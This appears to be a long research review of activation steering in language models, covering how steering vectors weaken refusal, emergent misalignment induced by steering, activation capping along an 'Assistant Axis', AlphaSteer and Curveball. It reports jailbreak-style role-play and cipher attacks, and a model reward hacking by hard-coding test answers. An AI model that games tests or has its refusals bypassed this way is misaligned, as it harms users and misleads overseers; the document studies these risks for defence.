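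The paper reports that this small change cuts curvature by a factor of up to 12, with a median of 4. Those figures compare the largest eigenvalue with the sixteenth, which limits the curvature that can remain after cleaning, and aren't measured drops in the vector's own curvature. For example, if a vector has 5% of its squared length along a direction of curvature 12 and the rest along directions of curvature 1, its curvature is 0.05 × 12 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.55 before cleaning and 1 afterwards.

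Steering along the sharp part alone reversed the intended behaviour on 53% to 100% of prompts across the 36 conditions. But vectors built from random directions also did so on 60% to 86% of prompts in most conditions. This may be because the scoring counts a reversal whenever the unwanted token ends up more likely than the wanted one, so it would count one even for a vector with no effect if the model already preferred the unwanted token. The clearest evidence comes from conditions where the rate was well above the random range, such as sycophancy on Llama, at 99% to 100%.

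The results for whole responses are stronger. Removing the sharp part improved the behaviour score in all 25 conditions tested. At one layer of Mistral 7B, the sentiment score rose from 0.67 to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1. On Llama, removing it also reduced the shift in next-token predictions by a factor of three to four. Azizi and colleagues also report that the sharp part alone shifts predictions about as much as the full vector, but they first scaled it up to the full vector's length, roughly six times its original size. The behaviour scores don't directly measure whether the text became more coherent.

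Sharpness alone doesn't show that a direction is off-manifold, because the main term in H is a pullback metric much like the one in FishBack, averaged over prompts. For one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, Azizi and colleagues compared the 15 sharp directions with the 15 in which activations from ordinary text vary most. The two sets overlapped about as little as random ones would, with an average cosine of 0.077, so the sharp directions are not the main directions of natural variation. But the model has 3,584 dimensions, and natural activations could still vary along the sharp directions by small amounts that later layers are sensitive to. Settling this would require measuring the natural spread along each sharp direction and comparing it with the size of the steering edit.

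### What carries over to steering

Adversarial examples most closely resemble steering vectors learned by gradient descent, since attackers also use gradient descent to find δ. Contrastive vectors are less likely to point in the worst direction, but they are usually much larger edits than adversarial ones. For both kinds of vector, actually staying on the manifold would rule out failures that depend on unnatural states, as it does for hidden pathways.

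Keeping edits on the manifold would not prevent on-manifold failures, because an edit can still move an activation to a natural state that the model handles badly. The image experiments suggest that the remedy is a model that generalizes better, which no constraint on the edit can provide. These failures matter for safety because even small activation changes can weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests.

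## Whether steering weakens refusal by leaving the manifold or by its direction

A steering vector meant only to shorten a model's answers can also make the model comply with more harmful requests. One explanation is that the edit produces unnatural activations, which disrupt refusal along with other behaviors. The other is that the vector happens to point partly against the refusal direction, so adding it weakens refusal.

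Subtracting the vector helps to tell these explanations apart. The vectors v and −v are equally long and should take an activation roughly equally far from natural ones, so disruption should weaken refusal both times. Overlap should weaken refusal with one sign and strengthen it with the other. If A(α) is the harmful compliance rate at strength α, the change has two parts:

- The reversing part is (A(α) − A(−α)) / 2.
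- The shared part is (A(α) + A(−α)) / 2 − A(0).

Suppose a model complies with 20% of harmful requests without steering, 45% at α = 1 and 5% at α = −1. The reversing part is 20 points and the shared part is 5. (The split is less reliable when the unsteered rate is near zero, because the rate then has no room to fall.)

### An audit of six models

In March 2026, Li and colleagues audited nine steering vectors on six chat models of 3 to 32 billion parameters: Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and four sizes of Qwen2.5. The vectors targeted traits such as sycophancy, openness and survival instinct, and none was meant to affect refusal. The team steered at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and used a language model to judge the answers to 100 harmful requests. They presented the requests both plainly and inside two standard attack templates, which make changes in refusal easier to measure.

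Harmful compliance rose by as much as 57 points and fell by as much as 50. On plain requests, it usually shifted by less than 15 points.

The trait a vector was meant to induce did not reliably predict its effect on compliance. Steering towards sycophancy or openness generally raised compliance, as one might expect from a more accommodating model, but steering towards opposition to LGBTQ rights or coordination with other AIs lowered it. Reversing a vector's sign roughly reversed its effect.

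Benign requests showed a similar pattern. In the Qwen models, increasing the strength of a self-awareness vector made false refusals rarer, while the anti-LGBTQ vector made them much more common. Overlap with the refusal direction predicts this difference, because the self-awareness vector points against that direction and the anti-LGBTQ vector points along it. Disruption doesn't obviously predict it.

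The text also remained readable. In 99.8% of the test runs, the judge rated fewer than 5% of answers incomprehensible. MMLU accuracy remained mostly stable, though it fell by up to 8.5 points on Llama 2 and rose by up to 12.3 on Qwen 7B.

To test the overlap explanation directly, Li and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each vector v and the refusal direction r̂. For each model, they then fitted a straight line:

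(A(1.5) − A(−1.5)) / 3 = γ₀ + γ₁ cos(v, r̂)

The left side is the average change in compliance per unit of strength. The table shows the fit for one attack template and the average size of the shifts in compliance before and after removing each vector's overlap with r̂.

| Model | γ₁ | R² | Average shift, original vectors | Average shift, overlap removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 1.5 | 0.02 | 1.4 points | 1.4 points |
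| Llama 7B | −36.5 | 0.87 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 7B | −82.1 | 0.87 | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| Qwen 7B | −125.2 | 0.85 | 13.5 | 11.2 |
| Qwen 14B | −180.7 | 0.91 | 20.6 | 17.4 |
| Qwen 32B | −193.4 | 0.88 | 12.7 | 10.2 |

For Qwen 7B, a vector with a cosine of −0.2 with r̂ should raise compliance by about 0.2 × 125 = 25 points more per unit of strength than one perpendicular to it. For Llama 7B, the same cosine adds only about 7 points. In Qwen 7B's 3,584 dimensions, a cosine of −0.2 is about 12 times larger in magnitude than is typical for a random vector.

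The smallest model was an exception under this template, but its compliance barely changed there, so the cosine had almost nothing to predict. Its R² was 0.66 on plain requests and 0.88 under the other template, within the range of 0.61 to 0.98 for the five larger models in those two settings.

This is good evidence for overlap, even with only nine vectors per model. But the left side of the equation subtracts one sign's result from the other's, so any effect common to both signs cancels out. A high R² therefore shows that overlap predicts the part of the change that reverses when the sign flips. Disruption could still cause the part common to both signs.

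### Why removing the overlap restores so little

A correlation doesn't show that the overlapping component causes the effect, so Li and colleagues also removed that component from each vector before steering.

If the coefficient of −125 were causal, this would cancel all 25 points in the example. In the experiment, the average shift on Qwen 7B fell by only 17%. Across the five larger models and all three settings, the reduction was usually 15% to 25%. The refusal direction therefore causes some of the change in compliance, but most of the change that the cosine predicts must come from something else that varies with the cosine.

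Li and colleagues suggest two reasons. Later layers may rebuild the component removed from the edit, and refusal may depend on several directions. Suppose a second refusal direction has a cosine of 0.5 with r̂, which is typical of the refusal directions that Joad and colleagues compared. If a steering vector has an overlap of −0.2 with each direction, removing its component along r̂ only halves its overlap with the second, to −0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = −0.1. The cosine with r̂ would still predict a vector's effect well if vectors that overlap more with one direction also tend to overlap more with the other.

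Refusal could depend on several directions even though Arditi and colleagues controlled it with one. Wang, Miehling and colleagues helped to explain this in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (October 2026). They call a behaviour one-dimensional if a single direction is enough to switch it both on and off, and extra directions add little. They tested refusal with sets of one, two, three and five directions, extracted in three ways, and counted a response as a success only if it was coherent.

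Refusal of harmful requests was one-dimensional in both models tested, Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. A single direction was enough to control refusal, but more than one direction could do so. All three extraction methods gave an effective direction on Qwen, and two did on Llama. A steering vector can therefore avoid r̂ and still affect refusal.

Wang and colleagues could not reliably control general refusal, even with five directions derived from the contrast between refusing and helpful answers to the same harmless questions. On Qwen, removing these directions also damaged coherence. The directions for safety refusal had little effect when the model was refusing because of an instruction to decline everything. Wang and colleagues tested only two small models, so it is hard to know how far these findings generalize, but they fit the partial results of removing r̂.

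### Learning which direction to remove

In August 2026, two members of the audit team proposed a better correction. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, argue that the standard refusal direction isn't necessarily the one through which a given vector does its damage. Their method, CAST, learns a separate direction b for each steering vector and removes it. It then restores the vector's original length:

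ṽ = v − (v·b)b

v* = ṽ · ‖v‖/‖ṽ‖

The search for b starts from a random direction and aims to restore refusal on 1,844 harmful prompts, subject to two limits. The corrected vector must produce nearly the same output as the original on prompts about the target behaviour, and it must not increase refusals on a set of benign prompts that look harmful. The method raises the penalty for a limit when the current vector breaks it and lowers the penalty otherwise.

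CAST measures refusal by the probability of words such as "cannot" and "sorry" in the first four tokens of the answer. For a set R of such tokens, with probability p(s) in the unsteered model and q(s) in the steered one, the loss is

D = Σ p(s) log(p(s)/q(s)), summed over s in R

If the unsteered model gives "cannot" a probability of 0.6 and steering lowers this to 0.3, the token adds 0.6 × log 2 = 0.42 to the loss. If steering raises it to 0.8, the token lowers the loss by 0.17. The search can therefore lower the loss by making the model refuse more than it did before steering.

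Li and Kasneci tested vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness. The table shows harmful compliance at α = 1, averaged over the three behaviours and seven test conditions (plain requests and six kinds of attack). The worst single combination of behaviour and condition is in brackets.

| Condition | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% (43.5%) | 9.0% (20.6%) | 1.5% (4.7%) |
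| Original vector | 35.0% (63.5%) | 26.8% (59.5%) | 12.5% (51.2%) |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% (61.4%) | 18.8% (35.9%) | 10.8% (51.4%) |
| CAST | 15.7% (29.5%) | 7.5% (20.3%) | 2.3% (8.3%) |

Removing the standard refusal direction undid 45% of the average increase on Qwen 14B, but only about 15% on the other two models. CAST undid nearly all of it on Llama and brought both Qwen models below their unsteered rates. It also worked against three kinds of attack that were not in its training data. The protection was weaker at higher strength. In the worst case, the corrected corrigibility vector at α = 1.5 still raised compliance on Llama by 12.5 points, compared with 47.2 for the original vector under the same attack.

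The corrected vectors kept most of their intended effect. Their effect on the target behaviour, scored by a judge from 0 to 10, was 105% of the original vectors' effect on Qwen 7B, 113% on Llama and 88% on Qwen 14B. Restoring the length may partly explain the figures above 100%, because it scales up what is left of the vector. False refusals didn't increase noticeably on ordinary prompts, and rose by at most about 4 points on borderline ones compared with the original vector.

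The two limits were necessary. When Li and Kasneci removed both for the corrigibility vector on Llama, false refusals rose by 50 points and the target behaviour became much weaker.

They conclude that the harmful part of a steering vector is separable from the useful part. But removing the harmful part should at most return compliance to its unsteered level, and on the Qwen models it fell below that level. To see how this can happen, consider a steering vector (−0.2, 1), where the first coordinate is its effect on refusal and the second is its intended effect. Removing the direction (1, 0) and restoring the length gives (0, 1.02), which leaves refusal at its unsteered level. Removing the tilted direction (0.94, −0.34) instead gives (0.35, 0.96), which strengthens refusal and keeps almost all of the intended effect. CAST may therefore be turning the vector towards refusal as well as removing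 something harmful from it.

Either way, the result is strong evidence that direction matters. The corrected vector is exactly as long as the original, so the size of the edit can't explain the difference in compliance. Li and Kasneci didn't measure how natural the activations were before and after correction, so the corrected edits might also lie closer to the manifold, although the search doesn't directly reward this.

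Removing one direction from each vector was enough. For the power-seeking vector on Qwen 7B, removing two lowered compliance slightly more but halved the vector's effect on behaviour, and removing four or eight gave no further safety benefit. The learned directions differed between behaviours, with cosine similarities from 0.24 to 0.84. When Li and Kasneci removed the average of the three directions from a new sycophancy vector, the increase in compliance fell from 10.6 to 4.7 points. Removing a direction learned for that vector instead brought compliance 5.5 points below the unsteered rate. The damage seems to come from different directions within a shared region of activation space.

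The method also worked on a vector for shorter answers, whose meaning has little to do with refusal. The original vector raised compliance on Qwen 7B by 8 points on average, while the corrected vector lowered it by 12.3 points and shortened answers just as much.

### When both signs weaken refusal

Llama 3.1 8B doesn't fit the simple overlap account. Under one attack, harmful compliance rose by 29 points when Li and Kasneci added the self-awareness vector at strength 1.5, and by 37 points when they subtracted it. So 33 points of the change are independent of the vector's sign and only about 4 depend on it, as one would expect from disruption.

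But CAST cut both increases to zero by removing a single direction from the vector without shortening it. If unnatural activations in general caused the increases, replacing one component of the edit with more of the others shouldn't have helped so much. Another possibility is that refusal requires two signals at once. A vector that weakens one and strengthens the other could then stop refusal whether it is added or subtracted.

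The best evidence for disruption comes from steering with random vectors. *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) found that this raised harmful compliance from 0% to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the request. With strengths chosen to preserve general ability, the average was 4.6% on Llama 3.1 8B and 3.8% on Qwen2.5 7B. The paper's judge counted incoherent answers as safe, so these figures don't come from gibberish.

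Vectors for individual sparse-autoencoder features, many of which represent harmless concepts, also averaged 4.6% on Llama. The 30 features that weakened refusal most had an average cosine of only 0.027 with the refusal direction. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that simple alignment with that direction isn't the main mechanism.

A co-author argues against overlap in a forum post, *Rogue Scalpel*. In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector has less than a 0.1% chance of landing near the refusal direction, but 39% of the random vectors made Llama comply with at least five of the 100 requests. Also, a vector that worked on one request usually failed on others, whereas weakening a single refusal direction should affect them all.

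A long vector can move an activation along the refusal direction without pointing near it, so the first argument is too strict a test of the overlap explanation. The cosine between a random vector and any given direction typically has a magnitude of about 1/64. A random vector 0.75 times as long as the activation would therefore typically shift it along the refusal direction by about 1.2% of the activation's length. A vector with a cosine of −0.2 would produce a shift of that size at only 6% of the activation's length. Half of all random vectors push towards refusal, but when the unsteered rate of harmful compliance is 0%, only the half that push away from refusal can change it.

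The variation between requests is harder to explain with a single refusal direction. It also fits poorly with the simplest version of disruption, which predicts that the same vulnerable requests will fail whichever vector is used. There is some evidence for that prediction, since average compliance on Llama ranged from 0.1% to 13% across categories of request. Random steering probably weakens refusal in general and also overlaps by accident with refusal directions that differ from one request to the next.

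Disruption may also explain more of the effect on plain requests than the regression suggests. On Qwen2.5 7B, the behaviour vectors in the audit shifted compliance on plain requests by 2.9 points on average, about as much as the random vectors did. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges and may have used vectors of very different lengths. Adding random vectors of matching length to the audit would show how much of each shift depends on direction.

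Another useful experiment would be to repair the randomly steered activations with Luo and colleagues' Generative Latent Prior and see whether refusal returns. It should return if random steering weakens refusal by pushing activations off the manifold. But the "evil" persona grew stronger after correction, which is a reason to doubt that repair would make steering safer in general.

### Broad misalignment from a narrow vector

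Steering can cause safety problems besides compliance with harmful requests. Earlier research found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated topics, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) showed in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* that a steering vector can have the same effect. They computed the average difference between the activations of a model fine-tuned on insecure code and those of the original model on the same prompts, then added this vector to the original model without changing its weights.

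The table shows the share of responses to one set of harmful requests that were both harmful and coherent.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Original with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.0% | 11.5% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.3% | 13.4% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.0% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.5% |

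In all six models, steering also had a larger effect than fine-tuning on a second set of requests. Cao and colleagues describe steering as the more severe risk, but they applied the vector at three times its original length, so the two columns don't compare interventions of equal strength.

The effect depended strongly on how the vector was built. Vectors from models fine-tuned on secure code didn't produce a comparable increase. Assuming the two kinds of vector were similar in length, this again suggests that the direction was responsible, since otherwise adding any fine-tuning difference would do similar damage.

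In a separate test on the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, misalignment peaked at moderate steering strength. It was 0.3% at α = 1, 37.4% at α = 2.5, 12.8% at α = 3 and 0% at α = 5, where only 4 of 313 answers were coherent enough to count. The final drop occurs partly because the measure excludes incoherent answers, and isn't a return to safe behaviour. It does show that extreme disruption is a different outcome from usable harmful output, which was most common at a strength where the model could still write a useful answer.

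### Compliance as a natural state

Keeping activations on the manifold wouldn't guarantee safety, even if disruption caused every change in refusal described so far. Unsteered models sometimes comply with harmful requests, as Qwen2.5 7B did on 2.4% of plain requests in Li and Kasneci's tests. The model produced the activations behind those answers naturally, so a rule that permits every natural activation must permit them too.

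Harmless requests provide many more natural activations that lead to compliance. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) studied vectors learned from benign data for purposes such as making a model answer in JSON format. These vectors moved the model's representations of harmful prompts towards those of benign ones and made the model less likely to begin its answer with a refusal. If an edit moves an activation all the way into the benign region, the model can comply through the same process it uses for harmless requests, without activating a hidden pathway.

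A correction that pulls activations towards typical ones could weaken refusal further. Suppose activations along the refusal direction are centred at 0 for harmless requests and 4 for harmful ones, both with a standard deviation of 1, and that harmless requests are 99 times as common. A steering vector moves a harmful request from 4 to 3. Although 3 is much closer to the harmful average, an activation there has about a 64% probability of coming from a harmless request. A denoiser that had learned this distribution would pull the activation further towards 0, weakening refusal more. In a real model, other coordinates would also provide evidence that the request is harmful, so the pull might be weaker or absent. Nobody appears to have tested this.

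One could define the manifold more narrowly, as the activations from harmful requests that the model refused. Keeping a harmful request's activation inside that set would preserve refusal, to the extent that the edited layer controls it. But building the set requires deciding which requests are harmful and which answers are acceptable, and applying it requires recognizing incoming harmful requests. Activation capping also relies on a similar choice, because it limits movement along a direction that researchers selected for its effect on behaviour.

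## Safety methods that keep activations within a normal range

Adding a refusal vector to every activation can make a model refuse almost every harmful request, but it also makes the model refuse many harmless ones. Some newer methods try to avoid these unnecessary refusals by editing an activation only when it leaves a normal range, or by moving it along a path fitted to normal activations. If these methods work better than constant addition, there are at least three possible reasons: the activations stay more natural, the method leaves most inputs unchanged, or the researchers found a better direction.

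### An axis for the assistant character

Chat models play a helpful assistant by default, but they can play many other characters. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the direction in activation space that separates the default character from the others in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

They drew up a list of 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and wrote five prompts for each. Under every prompt, the model answered the same 240 questions, which gave 1,200 answers per role. A judge model marked how fully each answer played the role. The team then averaged the activations over the answers for each role, and did the same for the model's ordinary answers. The Assistant Axis is

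v = (mean activation of the default assistant) − (mean of the vectors for fully played roles)

This is an ordinary contrastive vector. It lies close to the direction along which the roles differ most, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer. The consultant and evaluator roles are near the assistant end, and the ghost and bard roles are near the other end.

Models also drift along this axis without any attack. In simulated conversations, coding questions kept them near the assistant end, while therapy-like conversations and discussions about AI consciousness pulled them away. The team also had a model play a role in one turn, then gave it a harmful request in the next. The further the first answer was from the assistant end, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. However, distance along the axis doesn't fully predict harmful answers. The angel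 and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant end, but the model complied with harmful requests more often when playing the demon.

### A floor under one projection

Activation capping stops the model from moving too far towards the other characters. With v scaled to length 1, the rule is

h ← h − v·min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where ⟨h, v⟩ is the activation's projection on the axis and τ is the lowest value allowed. Suppose τ = 5. A projection of 3 gives min(−2, 0) = −2, so the rule adds 2v and raises the projection to 5. A projection of 7 gives min(2, 0) = 0, and the activation doesn't change. (Despite the name, this cap is a floor.)

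To choose τ, Lu and colleagues collected projections from 912,000 answers, some given as the default assistant and some as other characters. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of these projections, and the 25th gave the best balance of safety and ability. Capping helped only when they applied it at several layers at once. The best settings used layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama.

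They tested capping on 1,100 attacks that tell the model to play a character who would comply with a harmful request. Without steering, these attacks succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time across the three models, while the same requests without a character succeeded only 0.5% to 4.5% of the time. Capping cut the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60%, which from those starting rates leaves roughly 26% to 35% of attacks succeeding. Scores on four benchmarks, covering instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, were not noticeably worse, and some settings slightly improved individual scores.

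The team appears to have chosen the capping settings using the same attacks and benchmarks that produced these results, so capping may work somewhat less well against new attacks. They also replayed a few long conversations in which a model had encouraged a user's delusions or isolation. With capping, the model hedged about the delusions and suggested that the isolated users talk to other people.

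The floor, at the 25th percentile, is roughly equal to the default assistant's average projection. If the assistant's projections are spread evenly around that average, about half of them fall below the floor, and capping raises them even when nothing is wrong. Part of capping's effect may therefore come from slightly shifting activations during ordinary answers.

It is also doubtful that capping works by keeping activations on the manifold. The activations that occur when a model plays a role are natural too, and capping can make some of them unnatural. In the earlier example, two coordinates are almost always nearly equal, and each has a standard deviation of 1. The activation (−2, −2) is unusual but natural. A floor on the first coordinate at its 25th percentile, −0.67, changes it to (−0.67, −2). This new activation is 0.94 away from the line where the coordinates are equal, whereas natural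 activations have a standard deviation of 0.1 across that line.

Manifold steering fits a whole curve, whereas capping controls a single number and doesn't keep the rest of the activation within a normal range. Even all the main directions of variation between roles together explain only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chat. Researchers could use a generative model such as the Generative Latent Prior to check whether capped activations look natural, but Lu and colleagues didn't run this test.

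The choice of direction matters. Capping along the first principal component of the roles reduced harmful answers less than capping along the Assistant Axis, even though the two directions are similar. Both versions keep one projection within its usual range, so staying within a usual range can't fully explain the reduction.

### Capping against constant addition

Anthropic, where several of the researchers work, recommends capping over constant steering, which it says risks damaging a model's abilities. In its summary of the research, Anthropic describes capping as about as effective as constant steering against these attacks and reports that it reduced harmful answers by roughly 50%.

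Lu and colleagues also tested constant steering. Adding the axis at a middle layer significantly reduced harmful answers, and the model usually redirected the conversation to something harmless instead of refusing. But they report benchmark results for capping and not for constant steering at a strength that prevents as many attacks. It is plausible that capping reduces ability less, but they did not test this. A fair comparison would set a maximum loss of ability, as Raj does, and find the best result each method can achieve within that limit.

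Meek, Cox and colleagues came closer to such a comparison in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (October 2026). They studied reward hacking, which means scoring well on a test without doing the intended task. They gave Qwen3.5-27B programming problems with deliberately broken tests, which it could pass only by cheating, for example by hard-coding the expected answers. Without steering, it cheated on 27% of these problems and solved 75% of the original, unbroken ones.

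The team compared three edits at layer 35: adding a constant amount of a vector, setting a ceiling on a projection, and setting a floor. They had reason to expect a ceiling to work well, because the projection on their "hacking" direction was particularly volatile shortly before the model cheated. Ceilings did reduce cheating to 3% or less without a significant loss of ability, and floors tended to work less well. But adding a constant amount of a vector learned by gradient descent worked best, reducing cheating to 0% while the model solved 82% of the original problems.

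This is direct evidence against the idea that adding a constant vector must have worse side effects. The comparison is reasonably fair, since Meek and colleagues trained separate vectors for addition and for the ceiling. Adding an optimized vector was again the most effective method on 309 requests outside programming. However, the main tests cover only one model and one kind of misbehaviour, and simply giving the model written principles against cheating reduced cheating to 2%.

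Constant addition may still have effects that these tests missed. When the team added their contrastive hacking vector while the model wrote short stories, the characters lied more often, and subtracting it reduced lying by a smaller amount. A ceiling would not affect text whose activations stayed below it.

### A floor calibrated in English

The normal range depends on the inputs that researchers use to measure it. Lu and colleagues measured theirs in English. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) repeated the extraction in 31 languages on Qwen3-32B, using 30 of the original roles and 50 of the original questions.

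The axes differed considerably between languages. Their cosine similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish and averaged 0.74. Axes from two independent English runs had a similarity of 0.97, and those from two Swahili runs had a similarity of 0.89, so sampling noise explains only a small part of these differences.

The floor transferred worse to other languages. Yoo and colleagues projected the model's average default activation in each language onto the English axis, at the layers that Lu and colleagues had capped. Only the English default lay above the English floor. The other 30 lay below it, and the languages with the least text on the web were generally furthest below (a rank correlation of 0.83). Capping would therefore raise the average activation in all 30 languages during ordinary, harmless use. In Swahili, a method meant to act only on unusual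 states would behave much more like constant addition.

The experiments didn't include capping in these languages, so its effect on the answers is unknown. Capping might improve safety, because the default activations in low-resource languages lie closer to the role-playing end and earlier work found models easier to attack in those languages. It might also make ordinary answers worse.

The direction seems to transfer between languages better than the floor does. In nine languages, the model gave clear and useful help with 51% of harmful requests under an attack that makes it play a harmful character. Strong steering towards the assistant reduced this to 23%. Using each language's own axis instead of the English one made a statistically significant difference at only one strength of steering towards the assistant, where the difference was 1.8 percentage points. Setting a separate floor for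 each language is therefore probably more urgent than finding a separate axis.

### Steering that vanishes on harmless requests

AlphaSteer, from June 2025, defines normality by harmless requests. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, replace the fixed steering vector with one that depends on the activation:

h′ = h + λΔh

Δ is a matrix and λ sets the steering strength. The goal is for Δh to be almost zero for harmless requests and almost equal to the refusal vector r for harmful ones.

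Let the columns of a matrix H_b be the activations from many harmless requests. The first goal is then ΔH_b = 0, which means that every row of Δ must be perpendicular to every harmless activation. The vectors that satisfy this condition form the null space of H_b. The method builds it into Δ in four steps:

1. Compute H_bH_bᵀ, a square matrix with the same null space as H_b.
2. Find its eigenvectors and keep those with an eigenvalue of zero, as the columns of a matrix Û. Harmless activations have no component in these directions.
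3. Form P = ÛÛᵀ. Multiplying an activation by P keeps only its component in these directions, so PH_b = 0.
4. Write Δ as Δ̃P. Then ΔH_b = Δ̃PH_b = 0, whatever Δ̃ is.

In practice, the team treats a chosen share of the smallest eigenvalues as zero, so harmless activations still change slightly. They then use regularized least squares to choose Δ̃ so that Δ̃P maps each activation from a set of harmful requests close to r.

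Because the target is the same r for every harmful request, the solution has a simple form. Δ equals rwᵀ for some vector w, and the whole method reduces to

h′ = h + λ(w·h)r

This is ordinary additive steering, except that its strength depends on the input. Suppose the third coordinate is 0 for harmless activations and 2 for harmful ones. If we ignore the regularization, w = (0, 0, 0.5). The method then adds the full vector r to harmful activations and nothing to harmless ones. If a harmless activation instead had a third coordinate of 0.1, the method would add 5% of r.

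Sheng and colleagues tested three models against seven kinds of attack built on 100 harmful questions. The table shows the share of attacks each model resisted, followed by a utility score from 0 to 100. The utility score is the average of results on four tests: harmless questions that look harmful, general instructions and two sets of mathematics problems.

| Model | No steering | Refusal vector added to every input | AlphaSteer |
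|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48%, 67.1 | 100%, 29.1 | 92%, 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21%, 77.6 | 100%, 19.7 | 97%, 75.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 25%, 63.8 | 99%, 2.4 | 98%, 62.4 |

Both kinds of steering use the same refusal vector, so a better direction can't explain the difference. AlphaSteer also has no mechanism for keeping edited activations within a normal range. It adds roughly the whole refusal vector to a harmful request's activation, even if the result falls outside that range. Harmless activations stay within it because the method barely edits them. The benefit therefore seems to come from steering only when a request is harmful.

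The constant refusal vector is a weak baseline, because at this strength it made Llama refuse 96% of the harmless questions that look harmful. Surgical, an earlier method, is one of the stronger baselines. It removes the part of the vector associated with false refusals and adds the rest to every input. With Surgical, Llama resisted 83% of attacks with a utility of 59.3, and Qwen resisted 80% with a utility of 53.5. When Sheng and colleagues varied the steering strength, the baselines lost utility as they resisted more attacks, while AlphaSteer's utility hardly changed.

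Steering selectively helps only if the method can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Another baseline adds the refusal vector only when an activation resembles those of known harmful requests. With this baseline, all three models scored zero on both mathematics tests, and Sheng and colleagues think it misclassified the problems as harmful requests. AlphaSteer could make similar mistakes on harmless inputs that differ from those in its sample.

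AlphaSteer, a null-space method, made the models answer 1.2 to 2.8 percentage points fewer of the harmless questions that look harmful, so *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) is slightly too generous in describing such methods as inducing refusal only for malicious prompts. AlphaSteer also missed some attacks. On Llama, it resisted only 63% of those written in cipher. Sheng and colleagues note that they haven't tested larger models or reasoning models.

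### Curved and straight steering compared

*Curveball Steering*, from March 2026, is the nearest thing to a direct test of curved against straight steering on behaviours related to safety. It relies on kernel principal component analysis, which, unlike the ordinary kind, first expands each activation into products of its coordinates, so that (x₁, x₂) also supplies x₁², x₂² and x₁x₂. A straight line in the expanded space can correspond to a curve in the original one. Nobody has to write out the expansion, because a simple function gives the dot product of two expanded activations:

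k(x, y) = (x·y + c)^p

where c is a constant and p is 2 or 3. To steer an activation h, the method works as follows:

1. Convert h into 20 kernel components, φ(h).
2. Add α times a unit vector that points from the average of one class to the average of the other.
3. Convert the result back into an activation.
4. Add back whatever part of h the 20 components couldn't represent.

The method doesn't guarantee a natural activation. Its third step is approximate because many points in the kernel space don't correspond to any activation. A large α can also overshoot the target class, as in linear steering.

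To show that activation spaces are curved, the researchers trained variational autoencoders on activations and computed a distortion ratio for random pairs of latent codes:

R = (geodesic distance) / (straight-line distance)

They interpret values near 1 as flat and much larger values as curved. But the geodesic distance uses the decoder's pullback metric, which measures movement in activation space, while the straight-line distance is between the latent codes. A decoder that multiplies every code by 10 introduces no curvature, but every ratio would be 10, so a high ratio is weak evidence of curvature. Dividing the geodesic distance by the distance between the two decoded activations would fix this, because any flat surface would then give exactly 1. Comparing ratios between concepts has the same problem, since each concept's decoders can have a different scale.

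An experiment on artificial data gives clearer evidence. The researchers placed two classes on patches of a sphere in a 512-dimensional space and varied the sphere's curvature. Curveball and linear steering performed similarly when curvature was low, but when it was high, linear steering strayed about three times as far from the data. However, the researchers increased curvature by shrinking the sphere's radius from 100 to 0.5 while keeping the same range of steering strengths. The same step became up to 200 times larger relative to the sphere, so a weaker linear edit might have avoided much of the damage. Curveball also had an advantage because its third step in this experiment returned a weighted average of the original data points.

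The language-model tests compared Curveball with linear steering, which used a standard difference-of-means vector, on two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Phi 3.5 mini. For four behaviours, the researchers measured the largest increase in the probability of choosing the answer that matched the behaviour in a two-option question. For the other four, a judge model scored how strongly open-ended answers showed a trait, from 0 to 100. The table gives the increase with linear steering first and Curveball second.

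| Behaviour or trait | Llama 3.2 1B | Phi 3.5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 21 / 17 points | 2.1 / 93.4 points |
| Power-seeking | 16 / 47 | 2.9 / 14.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 15 / 28 | 2.3 / 6.7 |
| Self-awareness | 14 / 24 | 0.6 / 25.4 |
| Sadness | 15.4 / 19.5 | 85 / 100 |
| Excitement | 41.4 / 37.9 | 90 / 90 |
| Rudeness | 85.7 / 26.1 | 61 / 100 |
| Humour | 54.9 / 28.2 | 85 / 75 |

Curveball had the larger effect in 10 of the 16 comparisons and linear steering in five, with one tie. On corrigibility, the tested behaviour that a safety team would most want to increase, linear steering was slightly better on Llama, but Curveball was better by 91 points on Phi.

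There is some reason to doubt that 91-point gap. Linear steering hardly affected any of Phi's multiple-choice answers, even though it raised the same model's open-ended trait scores by 61 to 90 points. The linear vectors may have been too weak in the multiple-choice tests. The researchers shuffled the answer options, so a preference for one letter can't explain Curveball's result.

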